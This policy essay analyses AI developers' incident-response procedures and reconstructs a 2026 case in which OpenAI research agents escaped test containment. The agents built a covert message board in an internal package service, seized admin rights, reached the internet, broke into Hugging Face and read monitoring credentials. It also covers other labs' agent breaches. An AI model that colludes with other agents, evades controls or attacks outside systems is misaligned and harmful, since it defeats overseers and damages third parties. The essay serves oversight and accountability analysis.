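Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, and loss of control. It leaves other risks to the company's wider governance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Microsoft among its twelve developers, but a company can publish a safety policy without publishing an incident procedure.

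In the table, "Silent" means the framework contains nothing on the point. "Not established" means there is no firm basis for either answer.

| Company and document | Named roles for incidents | Severity levels | Internal time limits | Drills | Notice of incidents to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
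| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Unnamed "response teams" | A grading step, but no published levels | Silent, apart from legal deadlines | Silent | Silent |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
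| xAI, Frontier AI Framework, June 2026 | Unnamed "risk owners" | Silent | Silent, apart from legal deadlines | Silent | Silent |
| Microsoft, published safety policy | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

A company may have a procedure that its framework doesn't mention. OpenAI's incident plan is an internal document, and Google's could be too. But California's Attorney General probably can't enforce a promise as part of the framework if it appears only in an internal document. The arrangements described here are those that companies had published before the July 2026 incidents, and some have announced changes since.

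A company's general safety grade is a poor guide to how it handles incidents. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) gave xAI a failing grade and ranked it seventh. Yet xAI's framework has a page on how the company responds to incidents, and Google DeepMind's framework has less on the subject.

Companies now have a stronger legal reason to keep such commitments vague. In February 2026, less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Whether or not the claim is correct, companies' lawyers have probably learned from it that outsiders check a company's conduct closely against its framework.

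A legislature or regulator could require companies to file the missing details, such as their severity grades and time limits, confidentially. New York's new office could try this first.

### What existed before the laws

Most of the capacity to respond to incidents seems to predate the legal duties to report them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it could roll back a model worldwide or restrict functions such as tool use, and that its research, engineering, safety, legal, communications and policy teams coordinated closely on incidents. Google claimed "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities" in a 2025 filing on the OECD's transparency site. Anthropic says much of its compliance framework evolved from practices it had followed for years. An earlier version of its voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, had already committed it to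 keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, letting staff anonymously notify that officer of possible breaches, and developing internal procedures for incident scenarios.

Ordinary security work accounts for much of this, since companies would need people to deal with hackers even without laws on frontier models. OpenAI, for example, keeps a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan alongside its AI safety plan, and its security programme follows ISO 27001, a standard that any software company might adopt.

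The timing of changes to companies' public documents suggests that the laws prompted them to write down their procedures and governance, though it can't show how much the laws changed what happens when an alert arrives. OpenAI's framework now has a step for deciding whether an incident is legally reportable, and it assigns each regime to a legal entity. xAI (2025) last updated its earlier framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated there that it complied with the law. Google DeepMind first described its governance structure in the April 2026 version of its framework.

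Both Anthropic and OpenAI have separated the documents they publish for legal compliance from their voluntary policies. Anthropic says its compliance framework is for SB 53 and other rules, while its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what it considers best practice, even beyond what the law requires. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar distinction between its new framework and its Preparedness Framework. This separation is a reasonable way to avoid litigation over ambitious goals, but a useful incident commitment in the voluntary document may not be enforceable as part of the compliance framework. A false statement about that commitment could still be a violation.

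#### How many people do the work?

OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks give no headcounts. OpenAI's comes closest to describing staffing where it claims round-the-clock incident response for security (written as "27/7/365"). Neither that claim nor the on-call rotations OpenAI described to the Future of Life Institute show whether a frontier-risk specialist is on call at night.

Z.ai, which reported a round-the-clock roster, also claimed in the institute's survey that it could return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. It said it had tested a rollback in the past year, including on internal deployments. Including internal deployments matters because a company could easily practise withdrawing its public chatbot but not stopping the agents in its own research cluster.

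Job titles offer a little more evidence. OpenAI has a Head of Preparedness and a Chief Compliance Officer, and Anthropic's older policy created a Responsible Scaling Officer. These senior posts show only that someone is responsible for risk in general. Knowing how many people can respond to an incident on a Sunday, and what they may do without approval, would be far more informative.

### When the chain of command is blocked

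SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which employees can use if their manager won't pass on a warning. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for stronger protection in an open letter in June 2024, after a controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements.

To report a concern within the company, a covered employee needs only a good-faith belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The company must update the employee monthly and include its responses in a quarterly briefing to officers and directors. It must exclude from that briefing any officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing. During a live incident, a covered employee would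 do better to go straight to a colleague with authority to investigate, the state Attorney General or a federal authority. SB 53 also protects those disclosures if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law.

Critics object mainly that the law covers too few people. It defines covered employees by their responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute finds that this could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few members of a safety team who handle catastrophic risk, and expects that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, or outside evaluators, who may be the first to see a problem. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames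 the narrow coverage on late amendments to the bill, which excluded contractors and most staff.

Tech Policy Press also criticises the law's remedies for whistleblowers, arguing that the law's qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive and that it does not provide compensatory or punitive damages. The institute expects that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation could sue for damages and an injunction, but it agrees that the state's fine for retaliation, up to $10,000 per violation, would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million.

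The channel's anonymity may also be weak. If only a few dozen people are allowed to use it, a manager could often guess who wrote a detailed report about one test, and the law doesn't expressly forbid trying to find out. The institute also warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company. An employee who reports in good faith but without "reasonable cause" has no retaliation claim under the new law if the company identifies them.

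Defenders can reply, as the institute itself does, that the definition matters less than it seems because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. SB 53 greatly enlarged the list of possible violations. The general law now protects an engineer on a consumer product who reports the company with reasonable cause to believe that it failed to report a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or broke its own framework. The institute regards this wider range of reportable matters as the act's main success for whistleblowers.

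This reply works well once a deadline has passed, but it is much weaker before anyone has dealt with the alert. Two days after an agent escapes from a test, the company has not yet missed a reporting deadline. The engineer could claim that the company has broken its framework, but if it promised only to escalate incidents "as appropriate", it may not have done so. The engineer also has to form a reasonable belief about a definition that the company's own lawyers may be arguing over. Vague frameworks therefore weaken whistleblower protection as well as the Attorney General's powers. If the company instead promised something specific, such as a joint review within 24 hours of any unapproved connection, every employee could see when it had broken that promise.

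The institute also points out that if staff don't know whether the company has filed a report, some may go to the Attorney General unnecessarily. The company can avoid this with little effort by telling the person who raised the alert what grade it received, who is handling it and whether a report has been filed. That person can then object if any of this seems wrong, before anyone needs an anonymous channel.

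### One central team or several with a shared duty officer?

A central incident team would take every serious alert, keep a single log, apply one severity scale and call in specialists as needed. Alternatively, the security, product and frontier-risk teams could keep handling their own alerts and pass anything above a certain grade to a shared duty officer.

The central team's main advantage is that it sees everything. If two teams each hold half the evidence of an incident and each independently has a 90% chance of forwarding its half, the duty officer receives both halves only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the earlier example of the stolen weights, the missing half could be the evidence of the theft, and without it the hospital's call would look like an ordinary complaint about a chatbot.

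Central teams are expensive to staff properly. Keeping one post filled at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people at 40 hours each, so at least five. Separate posts for security, product and frontier risk take at least 15, and people who understand how a frontier model behaves are scarce. A developer could instead keep one duty officer at work at all hours, which takes five people, and have the specialists on call from home.

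Another problem is that the central team would not know a training environment as well as the researchers who built it, and could easily accept a plausible explanation for strange behaviour. Researchers might also stop thinking of incidents as their job. But researchers who triage alerts about their own experiments have an obvious interest in continuing those experiments.

OpenAI's public framework looks closer to the distributed design, because it has one plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents. It doesn't specify which plan governs an event that is both, such as an agent that breaks into another company. If only one plan is used, many of the people who should be told might never hear about the event, so a company with two plans needs one person who can invoke both.

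For most developers, the shared duty officer is probably the better arrangement, provided that every team's alerts go automatically into one log. The officer then doesn't have to rely on three teams remembering to forward them. This removes most of the central team's advantage, and the arrangement needs about a third of the round-the-clock staff. The officer also needs the authority to pause a run, call a lawyer and wake an executive without asking any of the three team leads, because an officer who can only pass messages between them adds another handover.

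A company can test the arrangement by planting a fictional incident on a weekend, with half the clues in the security logs and half in a model's transcripts, and timing how long it takes for one person to see both. A developer with most of its agents in research should run the drill in the research environment, where fewer people are watching for customer complaints and a delay is likely to last longer.

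## OpenAI's response to early signals, May to July 2026

Between May and July 2026, different groups of OpenAI staff each had some of the evidence that the company's agents were breaking out of their research environment. Nobody connected this evidence until 20 July, a week after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The public knows the sequence in some detail because OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August and let outside researchers read many of the agents' transcripts.

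Some of the agents were in training, while others were taking tests such as ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. They were supposed to work separately, and many were supposed to stay off the internet. They learned to use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages, to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied credentials, private data and source code.

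| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Posted the first known message for other agents | Nothing reported |
| About 26 May | Reached the internet despite the controls | An internal team noticed message-board activity and internet access |
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory | Nothing reported |
| 27 June | Kept those rights | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
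| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage | Responders opened a security incident and took the service offline |
| 7 July | Started new test runs | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | Nothing reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing reported |
| 17 July | | Staff asked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion the day before, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
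| 19 July | Took control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | Responders received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Responders linked the agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

### Late May: an internal team notices

The first people known to have noticed a problem were on what OpenAI calls "an internal team". Around 26 May, they observed several cases of unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board.

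OpenAI has published almost nothing else about this observation. It has not disclosed whether the team worked in security, research or frontier risk, how its members interpreted what they saw, whether they could have stopped a training run, or whether they told anyone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for responding to a security incident on 5 July, about 40 days later, did not know the message board existed.

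The behaviour in May may have been easier to recognise as a problem than later behaviour, because the message board began in training runs on ordinary tasks. One agent needed a protein database file that somebody had left out of its task, so it posted a note asking whether another agent had a copy. Agents are supposed to attack something in a hacking test, but not in a task like this one. If the team was watching such a run, it could hardly have assumed that the agent was doing what the task required.

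By then agents had also begun using other people's accounts on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's report, one agent used a publicly exposed user credential on 13 May to look for a file, and others used six such credentials on 26 May to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence connecting the 26 May activity to the July intrusion.

*OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports that independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found that agents had taken over two user accounts and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers from 13 May. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no sign that the agents had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went beyond what its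 report described.

Wiedermann-Moeller considers this a missed chance to prevent the July intrusion. He may be right, but he knew what to look for, and finding a few odd files is much harder for someone who doesn't know an attack is coming. The internal team's observation is more damaging to OpenAI, because the team noticed unauthorised behaviour that month without hindsight.

### 27 June: the on-call decision

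On Saturday 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. On-call responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents used Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

The responders therefore understood a good deal about what was happening, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The matter apparently went no further.

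OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Most likely, the responders took the alert as a sign that the test was working, since scanning a network looks normal in a test of hacking skill. That would explain the scanning but not the message board, because the test did not call for separate agents to contact one another, and Artifactory was part of OpenAI's infrastructure, not a practice target. On the severity scale suggested earlier, this would have been a grade 1 event, which security, frontier-risk and legal staff hear about within 15 minutes.

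The word "advised" also leaves their authority unclear. They may have had the power to stop the run and chosen not to, or they may only have been able to make recommendations to the researchers who owned it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the rules were unclear in June.

The decision gave the agents more time. They had obtained administrator rights over Artifactory the day before. The responders seem to have missed this, since the first evidence of the compromise that OpenAI reports comes from the next investigation. On 29 June the agents gained a lasting ability to run their own commands on the service.

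Stopping that one run might not have prevented the later intrusion, because other runs used the same service and shared credential. But a wider investigation would have had good evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the transcript of the first agent believed to have gained administrator rights. In it, the agent finds the message board and remarks that agents doing different tasks are helping one another. Anyone who read that transcript on 27 June would have had reason to doubt that this was an ordinary test.

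### 5 to 7 July: a repair and a restart

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. The following day, a Sunday, responders investigating an alert found an unauthorised user account and other changes that showed someone had gained administrator control of the service. They opened a security incident.

These responders had enough authority to act. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running less than six hours after they opened the incident. On 6 July OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory.

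OpenAI treated the event mainly as a software flaw and acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications for containment and alignment (whether the models were pursuing the goals their developers intended). The rebuild cleared the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI could later date the first message to the minute, so some record of the messages evidently survived, but the leaders of the response did not realise what the messages showed.

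This is hard to reconcile with the on-call staff's finding on 27 June, which linked the June activity to the message board. The leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July were unaware of the board and its significance. The on-call staff may have closed the alert without leaving a record that the July team would see, or a record may have existed that nobody connected with the outage. OpenAI has not explained which happened.

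OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. METR reports that researchers then launched at least tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for several days. The earliest runs that METR studied began at about 21:00 UTC that day. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet.

The repair closed the known route, but the agents found another. The research model that led the intrusion was in training while agents used the first message board and its internet access. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. Rebuilding the package service could not reverse any effect of that training. A frontier-risk specialist might have asked why the agents had started working together and what they would do once the tests resumed. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it consulted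 one before the restart, or who approved the restart.

### 8 to 21 July: intrusion, alert and disclosure

OpenAI's report describes no internal alert between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert on 19 July. During those 11 days, according to METR, about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts contained many warnings, including messages from agents that recognised the attack was wrong and refused to take part, but OpenAI's monitors for written reasoning did not run on these tests.

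Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, lists among the main findings that OpenAI learned of its role only about a week after the breach.

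*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's disclosure described an attack by autonomous AI agents. Twelve days before contacting Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders had found that someone had taken over one of its own services, and the on-call staff had traced earlier activity there to OpenAI's agents. Someone who knew all of this could reasonably have asked whether the attacking agents were OpenAI's own. The question would have been unusual at the time, since OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

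The alert that finally led responders to the cause came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July and concerned unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. They linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37 UTC. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in OpenAI's own security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine hosting their test environment. An immediate pause would probably have prevented most of this, but the responders first had to find out which test to pause.

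On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI realized that both companies were probably investigating the same incident, and told Hugging Face. It isn't clear whether Hugging Face already had the server name when OpenAI contacted it on 17 July. If it did, a fuller conversation that day might have identified the attacker three days sooner.

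The response after 20 July was much broader. Executives received regular reports, and staff from across the company took part. OpenAI still found it hard to shut down all work involving the research model's family. Staff reported by 23 July that they had done so, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and credited its security team with discovering the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement did not mention the earlier signals. Willison's timeline of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August includes the message board and the outage but omits the internal team's observation and the on-call decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported both, based on the technical report of 26 August, which came about 92 days after the May observation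 and 60 days after the June decision.

### How the delays compare with the reporting deadlines

The table shows how long each signal preceded the public disclosure on 21 July, and when three of the reporting periods described earlier would have expired if that signal had started them. The 72-hour period comes from the New York and Illinois laws, which were not yet in force. The 5-day period is the European Code's limit for a serious cybersecurity breach, and the 15-day period is California's.

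| Signal | Start of the intrusion | Days to public disclosure | 72 hours would end | 5 days would end | 15 days would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: internal team's observation | 46 days later | 56 | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: on-call decision | 14 days later | 24 | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July: security incident | 6 days later | 16 | 8 July | 10 July | 20 July |
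| 19 July: alert on account activity | 8 days earlier | 2 | 22 July | 24 July | 3 August |

These dates are hypothetical. The first three signals came before the intrusion into Hugging Face. A report at the time could have described agents that talked to one another without permission, reached the internet and, by July, took over an internal service. Whether any of this earlier activity was legally reportable is disputed, and California officials concluded that even the completed intrusion was not reportable.

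If the signals had triggered these deadlines, the length of the deadline would have mattered most for the June alert. A 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion began. California's 15-day deadline would have allowed a company to wait until 12 July, when agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. For the July incident, the 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the day the agents regained internet access, and the 15-day deadline on the day OpenAI realised what they had done.

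OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly before any deadline that the 19 July alert could have triggered. Although a public statement is not a report to a regulator, the timing suggests that the company could move quickly once its leaders understood what had happened, by which point most of the 56 days had passed.

### Was it a failure to detect or to escalate?

Forlini emphasises detection, and concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. That is accurate for the period from 8 to 19 July. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate probably somewhat overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind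 of behaviour.

The on-call staff had an alert 14 days before the breach and had traced it to the right test. Acting on that alert would have been more useful than a new monitor that gives a day's warning. OpenAI partly accepts this. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In its blog post of the same day, it writes "should have" and lists weak escalation among the causes.

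OpenAI's best defence is that the signals are clearer in hindsight. The company has not published how many alerts its on-call staff handled in June, or how many came from hacking tests that were working as intended. If there were hundreds, it is easier to understand why one did not stand out. This defence is weaker for 5 July, when responders had proof of a serious compromise. OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

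All three alerts from monitoring tools also came on weekends, the last two on Sundays. In its account of the incident, OpenAI does not say which of its on-call specialists were available on those days.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) relays a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to that report, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, and the employees said no extra security measures followed.

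The newspaper saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous, and their complaint was about monitoring in general. It would not have triggered any of the reporting deadlines, because it did not describe an incident. If the account is right, better escalation alone would not have been enough, because this warning reached executives and they decided not to slow down. The internal team's observation and the on-call finding, by contrast, seem not to have reached senior leaders.

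### What the outside inquiry could not examine

METR investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their report is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it was not meant to establish how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings.

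OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the test and the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May observation and the 19 July alert. The on-call decision and the July restart fell within that period, but none of the questions covered how staff handled them.

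METR also had very little evidence from before the restart. It saw only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced Artifactory on 6 July, and no message-board activity from the ten days before that. It relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing. It did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check the report's claims.

In interviews in late July and August, several researchers told METR that the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. Knowledge of the problem may have been fairly widespread before the intrusion, or the researchers may have learned of it only from the investigation.

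OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of the inquiry's scope and terms. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

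METR also says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its judgements during drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. This kind of compromise is probably unavoidable when an investigator depends on the company's permission. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures, and that it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

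The main gaps in the public record are these:

- which team saw the agents' behaviour in May, and whom it told;
- whom the on-call staff advised on 27 June, and what record they left;
- whether the July responders looked at that record;
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and whether frontier-risk staff took part;
- whether anyone considered, before 19 July, that OpenAI might have to report something.

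OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response. State investigators may learn more, because they don't need the company's permission. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, and Axios reports that Alabama's Attorney General has issued a subpoena and that other states have asked OpenAI to preserve internal documents. Those documents could fill several of these gaps if they include the on-call record from 27 June and the approval to resume testing on 7 July.

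## Delays in other 2026 incidents and the changes that followed

OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion about nine days after it began. In several other 2026 incidents, OpenAI and other developers were even slower. The table gives the four key dates for each incident, where established.

| Incident | Event | Developer became aware | Notice to victim or government | Public disclosure | Main source of delay |
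|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a fourth breach, found last | January | About August | Date unknown | September | Late detection |
| Anthropic: breaches of three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | Date unknown | 30 July | Late detection |
| Google: breach during a test | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | By 23 September | Slow attribution, then slow notice |
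| OpenAI: breach in Irregular's test | Unknown | 29 July | Date unknown | 4 August | Dependence on an outside tester |
| OpenAI: UK AI Security Institute's test | 25–28 July | 3 August | Unknown | 4 August | Dependence on an outside tester |
| Meta: breach by Muse Spark 1.1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown |
| OpenAI: posts on a German wiki | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 4 September, by outside researchers | OpenAI did not disclose it |
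| OpenAI: training run | 20 September | 20 September, within 15 minutes | Unknown | 25 September | Slow to stop the run |

These are only the cases that became public. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleged that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint says only 27 of these were publicly reported. No court has tested either number, and losing control of an agent doesn't mean that it attacked anyone. But if the numbers are right, the public has no dates for more than 50 incidents at one company.

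### Late detection at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its three breaches a week after it started looking. Nearly all of the delay came before that search, which the company says it began in response to OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic in September that nothing in its answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. His criticism seems fair, since the first breach had gone unnoticed for about three months.

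Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic, or at its testing partner Irregular, had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was supposed to read the network logs. He said Anthropic did not answer. If someone did notice, Anthropic had an escalation problem like OpenAI's as well as a detection problem.

The July search also missed a breach because the AI agent Anthropic used to look for test runs with internet access overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff found the transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's ongoing independent investigation. The transcripts showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, at least six months before anyone at the company knew. Anthropic's 31 August post on its security improvements did not mention this fourth breach. Two days later, Casar was still asking whether the company could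 confirm that there had been only three breaches.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This search was far more thorough than July's, but it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

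The company also changed its explanation of the breaches. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It later concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. In one experiment, researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from points in its original run and added clearer signs that the internet was real. The model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous.

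Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what its models believed. This is a reason to label early findings as provisional, but not to delay publishing them. Waiting for the full analysis would have left the public uninformed for weeks longer.

### Incidents that outside testers knew about first

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had breached a real website during a hacking exercise in Irregular's test environment. Irregular had told OpenAI about the breach six days earlier. The exercise's fictional target happened to share its name with the real website, and the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The model exploited a basic flaw in the site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers' models.

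Anthropic began its own review six days before Irregular contacted OpenAI, so that review may have led Irregular to check its other clients' tests. A developer without its own network records would have had to wait for Irregular or a competitor's announcement to learn what its model had done.

The UK AI Security Institute discovered its incident much faster. It began a test on 25 July with internet access deliberately switched on, and its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff contained the activity within about an hour. They identified 19 unauthorised events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model made a server containing attack code accessible from the public internet, though there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

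But the institute told OpenAI only on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity. It may have needed the time to work out which model had done what. Under the reporting rules, a delay like this doesn't count against the developer. If such an event were a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, the developer could report it to the AI Office 11 days after the tester detected it (6 + 5) and still meet its five-day deadline.

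A developer could reduce this delay if its contracts required testers to report any unexpected internet access within 24 hours, even if they don't yet know the cause. After the two incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees scope, monitoring and stop conditions with testers, and set up clearer processes for notification and escalation. It did not publish a deadline.

### The Medicare portal and the cases with missing dates

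On 18 June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Two delays make up those 84 days. For between 44 and 74 of them, depending on when in August OpenAI found out, the company did not know that its agents had accessed the portal. This slow attribution probably ended only because OpenAI was searching old runs after the Hugging Face intrusion. The remaining 10 to 40 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the access but had not told the government. Even if OpenAI learned of it on 31 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 3 September, a week before it gave notice.

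OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its response was "not good enough". Investigating an old intrusion takes time, but a government that runs a health portal needs to know early so that it can preserve its logs and check what the intruder took. OpenAI could have sent a short warning as soon as it had reason to suspect its agents.

It is unclear how quickly Google and Meta disclosed their breaches after discovering them, because the discovery dates are not established. Google confirmed in September that one of its models had been involved in a breach during a test in May. If Google discovered the breach in May, it waited at least three months to disclose it. If it found out in September, it disclosed the breach quickly but had failed to notice it for months. Meta disclosed its breach in August, but the date of the breach is not established either. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI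 agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* includes both companies among the developers whose models' breaches have alarmed security experts, but gives no dates for them.

The wiki episode became public in early September, when outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. The company promised a framework within weeks for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models.

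A developer whose agents have been posting on a website doesn't need an industry standard to tell the site's owner. But there was no clear standard for disclosing strange behaviour that falls short of a conventional security breach. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI made this point and conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand".

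### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI set out its repairs in its technical report of 26 August. The part on incident response starts from the observation that behaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. OpenAI is therefore adding a protocol for misalignment to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol has four parts:

1. severity-based triggers that define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents or runs;
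2. a procedure for sorting and escalating alerts, whether they come from a monitor or an employee;
3. a more specific list of the teams that must join each response;
4. clearer rules on who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

Each part corresponds to something that went wrong between May and July. Under the new triggers, the message board that staff saw in May would have required escalation even if it had done no damage. The rule on restarts would specify who could approve resuming testing, as happened on 7 July.

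The list of decisions does not mention reports to regulators. OpenAI's earlier Frontier Governance Framework already has a legal step for those reports, but the technical report doesn't explain how an alert under the new protocol reaches that step. A company could therefore follow the protocol, warn the victim and still start its legal analysis late.

In late August, the protocol was more a plan than a working system. OpenAI describes it under the heading "Changes made", but writes that it "will" establish triggers and that the company "is developing" the framework behind them.

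The monitoring changes were further along. OpenAI had extended its automated review of models' written reasoning to training and evaluations of frontier models, and aimed to cover every task in which a model has access to tools. It set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour, and those responders may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

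This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place. On 27 June, on-call staff found that the alert was real but still advised against stopping the test. Under the new rule, a real alert of that severity should lead to a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) shows that OpenAI had announced these time limits by 18 August.

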